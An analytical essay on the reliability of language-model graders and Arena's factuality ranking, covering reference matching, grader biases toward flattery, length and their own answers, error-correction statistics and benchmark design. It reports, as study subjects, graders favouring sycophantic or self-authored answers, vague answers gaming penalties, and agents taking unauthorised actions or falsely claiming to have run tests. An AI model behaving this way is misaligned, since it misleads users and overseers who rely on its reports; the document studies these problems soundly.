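Most of the tests described so far use a model grader. One grader compares answers with SimpleQA's references, others look for evidence for each claim, and GPT-4.1 checks whether answers meet HealthBench's criteria. This costs far less than paying people to read every answer from every new model, but the scores are only as reliable as the graders.

A grader's accuracy depends largely on the information it has. Suppose a model tells a tenant that the notice period is thirty days. If the grader has a reference answer of sixty days, it only has to compare two numbers. If it has the rental contract instead, it has to find the right clause and interpret it. If it has only two competing answers, it has to rely on what it learned in training or can work out.

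### Matching an answer to a reference

Language model graders make few mistakes when they compare a short answer with a reference. In OpenAI's check of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the grader wrongly rejected 15 answers. It may also have accepted some wrong ones, which OpenAI wouldn't have noticed because it investigated only the answers the grader marked as not matching the reference.

Longer exam answers are harder to match, because two people can express the same correct answer in different words or notation. Chandak and others tested language models as markers in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). When given a reference answer, even small recent models agreed with human markers about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Without one, the models' marks matched the human marks poorly.

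The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and others (*No Free Labels*, 2025) found that graders did worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and that references written by people helped. A weak grader with a good human reference could do better than a stronger grader with a reference written by a model. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from paying experts to write references than from buying a more expensive grader.

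### Judging a claim against evidence

Language models are less reliable graders when they have to check an answer against a document. In the second version of FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 accepted 73% of the accurate answers and rejected 68% of the inaccurate ones, even with the complete source.

These figures are low partly because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Suppose a grader judges each claim correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will wrongly reject about a third of accurate answers that contain 20 claims (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

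Many graders can't see the sources an answer cites. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that graders sometimes favoured superficial features, such as length or the year of a cited work, and didn't penalise inconsistent citations the way people did. It recommends giving graders access to the cited documents.

### Choosing the better answer unaided

Grading is hardest when the grader must choose between two answers with no reference or source. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which separately test whether a grader picks the answer people like and whether it picks the correct one.

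The preference test uses 16,038 Arena votes from 6,120 people. A grader scores a point when it picks the same answer as the voter. The correctness test uses 2,555 prompts from exams, programming tests and other tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, Frick and colleagues collected 32 answers from one model, and left out prompts that the model nearly always got right or wrong. They then showed the graders pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Both came from the same model, so a grader couldn't succeed just by favouring the better model's style. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

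The table shows three graders from 2024, each with two sets of instructions, taken from the automatic tests ArenaHard and AlpacaEval.

| Grader | Instructions | Picked the voter's choice | Picked the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | ArenaHard | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | ArenaHard | 66.5% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval | 62.8% | 56% |
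| Llama 3.1 70B | ArenaHard | 64.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |

The AlpacaEval instructions made Llama slightly better at predicting votes but worse at finding the correct answer. They lowered Claude's score by two points on the preference test and nine on the correctness test. A developer who checks a grader only against human votes could therefore choose instructions that make it less accurate.

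Claude, the best of the three, picked the correct answer in 86% of maths pairs but only 63% of pairs from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and 54% of programming pairs. Results were similar on JudgeBench, another 2024 test with pairs of correct and incorrect answers, where GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. Current models are far better at maths and programming, so these percentages are out of date. But there are still questions that current models can't answer, and an unaided grader is least useful on those.

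Frick and colleagues also trained nine versions of a small Llama model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes on them in Arena. A reward model's agreement with earlier votes was a better predictor of its version's popularity than its ability to pick correct answers was. Votes on the finished model would therefore tend to favour the reward model that best predicts what voters like, even if another is better at recognising correct answers.

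### Newer graders and human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models re-judge 4,000 Arena battles between nine language models. Each grader saw every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. Depending on the grader, 11% to 21% of its verdicts changed with the order. Han and Kim recorded a tie when the grader didn't pick the same winner both times.

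Median agreement with the voters was low, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason is that Han and Kim left out battles in which the voter had declared a tie, so every tie from a grader counted as a disagreement. The graders declared ties in 12% to 22% of battles.

The rankings depended heavily on which model graded the answers. Of the 36 pairs among the nine ranked models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered about 2 differently from the voters, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 about 6, and GPT-6 Luna about 15. A random ranking would order 18 differently on average.

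Surprisingly, Haiku, a small and cheap model, agreed with voters more often than Opus did. Opus may have noticed errors that the voters missed, or it may have preferred a different style. Han and Kim had only one vote per battle and didn't check the facts, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right. As they point out, agreeing with voters more often doesn't make a grader's verdicts more correct.

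### Flattery, vagueness and length

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested what graders like by having a model exaggerate one feature of an answer while trying to keep the rest the same. For flattery, they used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. One version of each answer was neutral, and the other praised or agreed with the user. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

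People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, while three model graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 10 points, which is too little to explain the gap. So replacing human voters with these graders could make a model more sycophantic, even though Sharma and colleagues found that human votes reward agreement too.

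The graders also differed from people in how highly they rated long and vague answers. A specific answer to a question about the benefits of exercise might be that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. A vague answer might be that it helps with weight and supports health, which is harder to prove wrong because it contains so little information. The graders' preference for vague answers is a problem for any test that also penalises errors, because a model can get a high rating and avoid the penalty by being vague.

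*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve graders with human judges and found that ten favoured longer answers more than people did. When people declared a tie and a grader picked a winner, it picked the longer answer about 69% of the time. If length didn't matter, that figure would be near 50%.

Training can reduce these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

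### Do graders favour their own answers?

Arena reports in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a post of 30 September 2026, that model graders choose their own answers 70% more often than human voters choose those same models' answers. The 70% is a relative increase, and Arena's summary gives neither of the two rates. If voters chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, a 70% increase would mean the model chose its own in 68% (0.40 × 1.7). If voters chose them in 20%, it would be 34%.

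In the study Han and Kim describe, twelve models re-judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most of them favoured their own answers and those of closely related models. The models agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

Arena compared the graders with voters, who also make mistakes. If voters prefer a wrong answer because it is friendlier, a grader is right to choose its own correct answer instead. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used tasks with one correct answer to separate justified from harmful self-preference.

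A grader may also choose a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself, whoever wrote the answer. Suppose it believes that Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931, when the real year is 1932. It will prefer an answer of 1931 whether that answer is its own or another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, estimate that accounting for such mistakes could reduce the error in measuring self-preference by 89.6%. Both favouritism and shared mistakes make scores less accurate, but hiding which model wrote each answer would help only with favouritism.

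In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then each ranked all eight answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models placed it. Even models with some of the weakest answers did this. This compares the models' rankings with each other rather than with physicians' rankings, so it doesn't show which rankings were right.

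Other experiments found little or no self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising texts to meet requirements a program could check. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable preference for related models among three model families. Clear requirements may reduce favouritism, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

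Graders don't always favour their own company's models. In Han and Kim's test, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite did, but Anthropic's Haiku rated the company's models lower than voters rated them. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

One possible cause of self-preference is that models can recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models that were better at this also favoured themselves more. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms. But when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the answers, the bias returned, perhaps because the grader could still recognise its own ideas.

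A tester can also exclude graders from the same family as the models being tested. This doesn't help if another company trained its model on the grader's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that graders favour such models too, and that this bias is harder to detect than others. A buyer may be unable to find out where a model's training data came from.

### Correcting the score with a small expert-marked sample

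Testers can estimate how often a grader is wrong by asking experts to mark a random sample of the same answers. They need both the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). The false positive rate is 1 − specificity.

The answers that a grader accepts are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

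Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The estimated true rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. About 7% of all the answers are wrong but accepted and about 4% are correct but rejected, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out and the correction is small.

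With a weaker grader, the correction can be large. GPT-5's results on FACTS Grounding imply a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.68. If GPT-5 accepted 70% of one model's answers and 60% of another's, the formula would put their true rates at 93% and 68%. The ten-point gap more than doubles because the formula divides it by 0.41. Errors in the grader's measured sensitivity or specificity also have a large effect.

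A small expert sample leaves a lot of uncertainty, even with a better grader. Suppose that in the first example the experts mark 200 answers and find 154 correct and 46 wrong. The estimate of the grader's specificity then depends on only 46 answers, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. The corrected score has a likely range of 71% to 83%, even if the grader marks a million answers.

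The tester could get the same range from the experts' marks alone. Better statistical methods, which combine the experts' marks with the grader's, could reach that precision with nearly half as many expert marks. But Han and Kim report that Dorner and others proved such methods cannot reduce the number of expert marks needed by more than half when the grader is no more accurate than the models it marks.

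Testers could save more by measuring sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every new model, but the correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose models A and B are both right 77% of the time, and the grader has a specificity of 0.70 for A but only 0.50 for B, whose mistakes are more convincing. The grader accepts 80% of A's answers and about 85% of B's. If the tester uses A's specificity for both, the formula correctly gives 77% for A but gives 84% for B.

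A grader's error rates probably differ in practice from one model to another. It may accept more errors from a related model, from one that flatters the user, or from a newer one whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Experts therefore need to mark some answers from each model, including enough wrong ones to estimate the grader's specificity for that model. If a model is right 95% of the time, they would have to mark about 1,000 answers to find 50 wrong ones.

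### Do models check facts better than people?

OpenAI's fact-checking grader may well have found more real errors than people did, as the company claims, because a program can look up every claim, whereas people get bored. But GPT-5's 68% on inaccurate FACTS answers isn't directly comparable with the crowdworkers' results in Hosking and colleagues' study, because the answers and the standards were different.

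A grader can find more errors without being more accurate, since one that flags everything will find every error. Farrow and colleagues' claim-by-claim checker caught most of the planted medical errors, but it also flagged something in more than half of the unaltered answers.

OpenAI's inspection of the disagreements also misses any mistakes that the grader and the human checkers share. Suppose they judge 100 claims and agree on 75, and inspection shows that the grader was right on 20 of the other 25. The grader then got 15 more claims right than the people did. Its accuracy is 95% if everything they agreed on was right, but 85% if they made the same mistake on 10 of the 75.

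The claim is weakest when the grader is compared with specialists who have enough time. Tests of a grader usually treat experts' judgments as the standard, so they can show that it is good enough for a particular job, such as finding claims for a specialist to check first, but not that it is better than the experts.

### When both models have learned the same falsehood

Suppose a country raises its legal notice period from thirty to sixty days after two companies have trained their models. When a tenant asks about the period, one model answers thirty days. The other model has learned the same outdated rule and, grading without help, marks the answer correct. It would have a good chance of catching the mistake if it were given a current reference answer or the text of the new law.

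A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* explains why having a model mark its own answers is a particular problem. To judge an answer, the grader has to answer the question again, at least implicitly, and compare the results. Two copies of one model are more likely to reach the same wrong answer than two different models are.

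Using graders from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. If three graders each accept 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 2.7% of them. But if 20% of wrong answers repeat a falsehood that all three graders have learned, all three will accept at least that 20%.

Han and Kim found that three graders from different companies all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of battles. If their disagreements were independent, this would be expected in only 3.5%. The voters may have been wrong in many of these battles, so this doesn't prove that the graders shared false beliefs. Han and Kim also cite Kohli, who tested graders on whether one sentence follows from another and found that their errors were strongly correlated and that the best single grader did at least as well as a panel.

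An expert-marked sample can reveal the problem if the experts know about the new law. They would mark the outdated answers wrong, the grader's specificity would fall, and the correction would lower the model's score. But the correction adjusts only the total score and doesn't show which of the answers the experts didn't mark contain the outdated rule, so a developer who used the grader's verdicts for training would still reward those answers.

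## What would it take to measure correctness on the questions people really ask?

Tests with reference answers or rubrics measure correctness on questions that somebody chose in advance. Votes cover whatever people ask, but they don't show which answers were true. In July 2026, Arena tried to measure correctness on the questions its users ask by fact-checking the answers in its battles.

### How Arena turns fact checks into wins

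Arena draws a random sample of battles and splits both answers in each into atomic claims. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and verifiable on the web. *Factuality in the Arena*, Arena's announcement, gives examples. The claim that the current US president is 82 years old qualifies, whether or not it is true. Arena excludes the claim that he is doing a good job, as well as a line in a story about an eight-year-old boy called Bob.

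Several search agents, which are language models that look things up online, then estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims whose truth it has already established. If the calibration works, about 80 in every 100 claims given a probability of 0.8 are true.

Arena then averages the probabilities for each answer and converts the gap between the two averages into a partial win:

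factuality outcome for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(average for A − average for B) / T))

An outcome of 1 is a complete win for A, 0 is a complete loss, and 0.5 is a tie. T is a fixed number called the temperature. With a lower T, the same gap gives an outcome closer to a complete win.

Suppose a user asks two models about Marrowby Bridge, the invented bridge from earlier, and the search agents return these probabilities:

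| Claim | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch designed the bridge | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It carries cars | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| It opened in 1932 | 0.92 | |
| It opened in 1931 | | 0.20 |
| Ada Finch was an engineer | | 0.90 |
| It crosses the River Marrow | | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The gap between A and B is 0.15. With an invented temperature of 0.1, the outcome is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.82, so A gets 82% of a win and B gets 18%. With a temperature of 0.05, A would get 95%. Answer B contains more true statements than A, but averaging does not reward it for having more.

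Arena sets the real temperature so that factuality outcomes vary as much as human votes do. This probably requires a low temperature, because most votes are outright wins or losses. If 30% of votes were ties, for example, a typical factuality outcome would have to be about 0.92 to 0.08 to match them. A model could then lose most of a win because of one doubtful claim in a short answer.

A true but obscure fact could also lower an answer's average, because the agents would find little evidence for it.

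### When an answer makes no claims

A model can avoid false claims by making none, so Arena needed rules for answers without any verifiable claims.

| Verifiable claims in the battle | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| Both answers make some | Partial win, according to the gap |
| Only one answer does, and they are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one answer does, and they are false on the whole | Loss for that answer |
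| Neither answer does | None, although the vote still counts |

Under these rules, a model that never makes a claim can't lose on factuality. It ties with truthful models and beats untruthful ones, so its average outcome would be a little above 0.5. Arena relies on votes to count against such a model, since few people vote for an uninformative answer.

### One rating from two kinds of evidence

Arena then fits one Bradley–Terry rating per model to the votes and the factuality outcomes together. It looks for the ratings that minimise

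total mismatch = 0.75 × mismatch with votes + 0.25 × mismatch with factuality outcomes

It also adds a small penalty that keeps ratings from becoming extreme. The mismatch is the quantity that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit minimises. For two models, if A wins a share v of the votes and the ratings predict a share p, the mismatch with the votes is

−[v ln p + (1 − v) ln(1 − p)]

The mismatch with the factuality outcomes has the same form, with A's average outcome f in place of v. Adding the two in the proportions above gives the same expression again, with 0.75v + 0.25f in place of v. It is smallest when

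p = 0.75v + 0.25f

(This leaves out the small penalty and assumes that Arena averages each mismatch over its own set of battles.)

If A wins 45% of the votes against B but has an average factuality outcome of 0.60, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 48.75%. B stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from about 35 rating points to 9.

### What the fact checks found

Arena has labelled more than 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from roughly 130,000 battles in its main ranking, Text Arena, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 battles in Search Arena, where models can use the web. At least one answer made a verifiable claim in 76% of the battles in Text Arena and 88% of those in Search Arena.

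The search agents judged 87% of claims true in Text Arena and 89% in Search Arena. But answers in Search Arena averaged nearly ten claims, compared with five in Text Arena, so an average answer contained about 1.1 false claims with web access and 0.65 without it. If errors were independent, about 69% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one error, compared with 50% of five-claim answers. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so both percentages are likely too high. People also ask different questions in the two arenas, so these figures don't show how web access affects accuracy.

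Models did best on mathematical tasks and worst on legal and government ones, although Arena calls the differences between fields slight.

Factuality and preference had only a weak positive correlation across models, which Arena takes as evidence that votes don't capture much of what the factuality scores measure. That is plausible, but errors in either score also weaken a correlation. If the true correlation were 0.5 and only half of the variation in the factuality scores reflected real differences between models, the observed correlation would be about 0.35 even if the preference scores had no error.

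Most of the models with the highest preference scores lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. The same would happen with almost any second measure only weakly related to votes. If factuality were unrelated to popularity, the most popular models would on average be no more factual than the rest, so including it would lower their scores.

The differences between companies are more informative:

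| Company | Effect of more weight on factuality | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up or flat | Steadily improving |
| SpaceXAI | Up or flat | Fell with Grok 4.1, then recovered |
| Anthropic | Down or flat | About the same over the past year |
| Google | Down or flat | About the same, with Gemini 2.5 still the most factual series |
| Meta | Large drop for Muse Spark 1.1 | Much improved, but behind the leaders |

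Baidu's Ernie 5.1 also dropped heavily. Most openly available models lost points, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and Tencent's Hy3 preview did not.

Preference scores rose at nearly every company over the same period, so OpenAI was the only one whose models steadily improved on both measures. The two rankings can therefore rank companies differently. In mid-October 2026, IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed seven models from Anthropic, two from Google, one from Meta and none from OpenAI in the top ten of the ordinary ranking.

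### Is there any outside confirmation?

Arena's announcement shows a sample of the extracted claims but gives no error rate for the search agents, and no outside group appears to have rechecked a random sample of their verdicts. Correcting the 87% figure for the agents' mistakes would require measured error rates. For example, if they wrongly reject 5% of true claims and accept 20% of false ones, the corrected figure would be 89%.

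Other tests rank the companies differently. AA-Omniscience tests factual recall and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Among models from the first half of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on this test with 33, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20. A later list has Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by two Claude models. Arena's ranking raised OpenAI's models and lowered Google's and Anthropic's.

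GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly (57%), so its score of 20 means it got 37% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was no higher, so it got at most about 24% wrong. GPT-5.5 apparently guessed more often on hard questions. Such guesses may be rare in everyday conversations, where most claims concern familiar facts, so both rankings could be accurate for what they measure.

An older test, which measured how often models added information when summarising news articles, matches Arena's findings for one company but not for another. In August 2025, TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported rates of about 0.8% to 1.5% for OpenAI's best models and 4.2% to 4.5% for two recent Claude models. Grok 4 was among the worst at 4.8%, though Arena calls it "solidly factual". Adding an unsupported detail to a summary is a different mistake from getting a date wrong,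 so neither result disproves the other.

Arena's recent changes to its other automatic scores are a reason for caution. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its score for how well agents respond to correction used to count only whether they fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena replaced that formula in September 2026. In October it replaced another score, whose rules had sometimes flagged correct program runs as failures. Arena deserves credit for publishing these faults, but they came to light only after the scores had gone public, and the factuality checker could have similar ones. As of 26 October, the changelog had no entry about the factuality ranking.

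### What a 25% weight means

If the factuality outcome has a weight of 25%, one percentage point of the vote counts as much as three points of factuality. This ratio is a judgement about what matters to users, and data cannot show that it is correct.

According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a 25% weight on factuality is high enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring well while still respecting human preference. The announcement makes the stronger claim that such models will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". Whether this holds depends on how close the competition is. In the October ranking, first place led tenth by 31 points, so it would be expected to win 54% of votes between the two. It would fall behind if its average factuality outcome against the tenth model were below about 0.37. But a model that wins 60% of votes against a rival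 would stay ahead with a factuality outcome of only 0.30 (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 52.5%).

The temperature also affects the exchange rate. Suppose A wins 45% of votes against B and needs a factuality outcome of 0.65 to tie. At a temperature of 0.1, A's claims would have to be about 6 percentage points more likely to be true than B's on average, but at 0.05 only about 3 points. Arena chose the temperature to match the spread of the votes, which is unrelated to how much harm a false claim does.

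Arena argues against giving its checks a weight of 100% because they are "very pedantic" and would favour answers that say very little. It suggests that people would prefer a brief, wholly true answer to a detailed one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. That seems too strong, since a tenant would probably accept a shorter answer to avoid a wrong notice period, even though only a month's rent is at stake. If the checks are pedantic, counting serious errors separately would be more useful than reducing the weight of all errors.

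Users can't change the weight yet, although Arena says its method would allow it. The leaderboard also ranks by preference by default, and users have to turn on the factuality ranking under the filters.

### Errors that a web search can't find

Checking only claims that can be verified on the web misses many of the mistakes that matter to users. If a model misreads the notice period in a rental contract that a user pasted in, checking the web won't reveal the error. Arena gives the example of a model that says it ran all the tests on a program when it ran none.

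Arena's Alignment Index, a separate ranking introduced in October 2026, covers some false statements of that kind. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents, based on unauthorised actions, statements attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished work or performed checks. It doesn't cover ordinary questions about a document, bad reasoning from true facts, or the omission of an important warning.

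A fact-checker can get even simple facts wrong. Arena's help page gives "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall" as an example of a false statement. The tower was 324 meters tall for years, but a new antenna raised it to 330 in 2022, so the statement is true. This is only an example, but a search agent that relied on older websites could make the same mistake.

### Who pays for the ranking

Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks. Annualised revenue from this service reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly if a few large laboratories left. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reports that Arena raised another $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

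The company presents itself as the neutral third party that the industry needs, and LMArena had already promised in 2025 that it would "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space". There is no evidence that customers influenced the factuality ranking. Most of the models that ranked highest by preference lost points under it, which would be surprising if the ranking were meant to favour their developers.

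Arena makes many choices that affect the order of its ranking, including the temperature, the weight, the treatment of abstentions and the default view. A company that ranks its own customers has an incentive to avoid choices that would embarrass them, even if nobody asks it to. The laboratories also have a lot at stake. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the scores were influencing billions of dollars of investment.

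Arena also offers academics up to $50,000 per project for research on AI evaluation and invites proposals to examine existing methods. Selected projects may get access to its data. Such research could provide the outside check that the factuality ranking lacks, but Arena would still choose which researchers get the money and data.

### One blended score or two separate ones

Suppose models A and B have the following results against the same average rival.

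| | Share of votes | Factuality outcome | Combined win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 0.35 | 50% |
| Model B | 45% | 0.65 | 50% |

A blended ranking would show A and B as tied. Someone who wants help with a novel would probably choose A, and a law firm should choose B, but neither could tell that from the combined score. Reporting that A leads whenever factuality has a weight below 25% would be more useful than reporting a tie.

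Scoring correct and false answers separately also shows why a model does well. Artificial Analysis (2025) traced Anthropic's early lead on AA-Omniscience to fewer false answers rather than more correct ones.

The best argument for a blended score is that people pay attention to a single headline ranking. With two rankings, each developer can advertise the one where it places higher. Developers could ignore an optional factuality setting as easily as they can ignore the separate abstention tests that Kalai and colleagues discuss.

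A leaderboard could avoid most of this problem by always showing preference, accuracy and the number of claims side by side, and letting users choose the weights for a combined ranking. If it needs a default ranking, it should publish the weight used and show which positions would change if that weight were, say, 10% or 50%. Buyers would still disagree about the right weight, but they could see how much it affected the ranking.

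### A better benchmark

A better benchmark would start with a random sample of prompts from people who wanted an answer, not from people testing a model. One promising source is Arena, which since March 2026 has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two models. These battles begin in the middle of a real conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder. Users would have to consent to their prompts being reused, and the benchmark's developers would have to remove personal details. Hospitals and law firms would need to contribute some of their own prompts, because few of their questions reach a public website.

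No single method can check everything people ask, so the testers would then sort the prompts by what could settle the answer.

| Kind of question | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One settled answer | Who won an award in 2010? | Reference answer |
| Answer in a supplied document | How much notice does my rental contract require? | Comparison with the document |
| Many facts, no fixed answer | What is the history of this bridge? | Claim-by-claim check, plus a list of essential facts |
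| Program or calculation | Write a script that adds up my invoices | Running it on test cases |
| Professional advice | What can I take for a headache with warfarin? | Rubric, plus a search for errors it doesn't list |
| Taste | Write a scene with a wicked lamia | Votes |

Each group should have its own score, along with its share of all prompts. That share is uncertain. At least one answer made a verifiable claim in 76% of Arena's battles, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only 12 responses with factual claims in their sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Arena's users may ask more factual questions, or its program may count statements that two human readers would ignore.

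The experts who mark the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them or which answer won the vote. All the answers should appear in the same plain format, since presentation affects judgements of accuracy. Two experts should mark each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements.

The prompts should also be private, so that developers can't train on them. Keeping them private is hard, because a tester who sends a prompt to a company's model also sends it to the company. A contract can forbid the company from keeping it, but the testers should still replace part of the set regularly. Publishing the retired prompts with their marks would let outsiders check old results without revealing the questions in current use.

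If a program does most of the marking, experts should check a random sample of its verdicts for every model, and the published results should include how often the program accepted false claims and rejected true ones.

Funding for the ranking should come from a source the ranked companies don't control. A public research agency could pay, or every laboratory could contribute a fixed fee to a fund run by an independent board. The organisation that publishes the ranking shouldn't also sell advice to the companies in it. Independent funding gives the owner of a checker less reason to hide the checker's errors, though it won't correct them.

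### How many claims, and at what cost

The necessary size depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose one model's claims are true 87% of the time and another's 89%. With five claims per answer, the better model makes one fewer false claim in every ten answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.87 × 0.13 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.02²

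or about 4,100 claims. The first term reflects the two chosen probabilities, and the second is the random variation in the two models' results.

This formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses two engineers with the same name may get the birthplace, the employer and the bridge wrong. If each answer has five claims and the correlation between them is 0.2, the number of claims needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 7,400, which requires nearly 1,500 answers. The next table gives the numbers for other differences, assuming that an expert needs five minutes per claim.

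| True claims, model A and model B | Claims per model if independent | Claims per model with a correlation of 0.2 | Expert hours per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% and 88% | 17,200 | 30,900 | 2,580 |
| 87% and 89% | 4,100 | 7,400 | 620 |
| 87% and 92% | 590 | 1,060 | 90 |

Halving the difference in accuracy that a benchmark must detect roughly quadruples the number of answers it needs. A benchmark that tried to separate models one point apart would use most of its answers on a distinction that few users would notice. Giving both models the same prompts helps, because a hard prompt then affects both. If their accuracy on the same prompts has a correlation of 0.3, the number of answers needed falls by 30%.

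The cost depends on who does the checking. For each model, 620 hours of checking would cost about £8,100 at the £13 an hour that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically earned, or £62,000 at an assumed £100 an hour for a specialist. Having a second person check every claim would double either figure. Min and colleagues paid only about $4 to check a biography with 26 to 41 claims, and at that rate 7,400 claims would cost around $1,000. But their freelancers only had to look up facts about people on Wikipedia, which is easier than checking answers to most legal questions.

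Checking 20 models' answers with one specialist per claim would cost about £1.2 million. That is more than most university groups can afford and far more than one of Arena's $50,000 grants, but a small fraction of Arena's annualised revenue in June. An automatic checker could reduce the cost, though by no more than about half if it is no more accurate than the models it checks.

Arena's own sample is large enough to detect small differences. Its 1.3 million Text Arena claims would provide 7,400 claims for each of about 175 models. The main uncertainty therefore comes from the checker. If the search agents are 2 percentage points more lenient towards one company's answers, a few thousand expert verdicts might correct the result, but checking another million claims won't.

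### Do users end up with the right answer?

Even a perfect fact check measures only the model's text. People ask questions to decide something, and they can leave out a vital detail, misunderstand a correct answer or follow the wrong suggestion when the model offers three. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference these mistakes make in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

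The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know that answer, had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's.

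| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users' responses included a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would.

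The conversations show where correct information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% when they saw the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with only part of the necessary information, and seven of them added more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users then chose among the suggestions, and 38.7% of the conditions on their final lists were correct.

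The models caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

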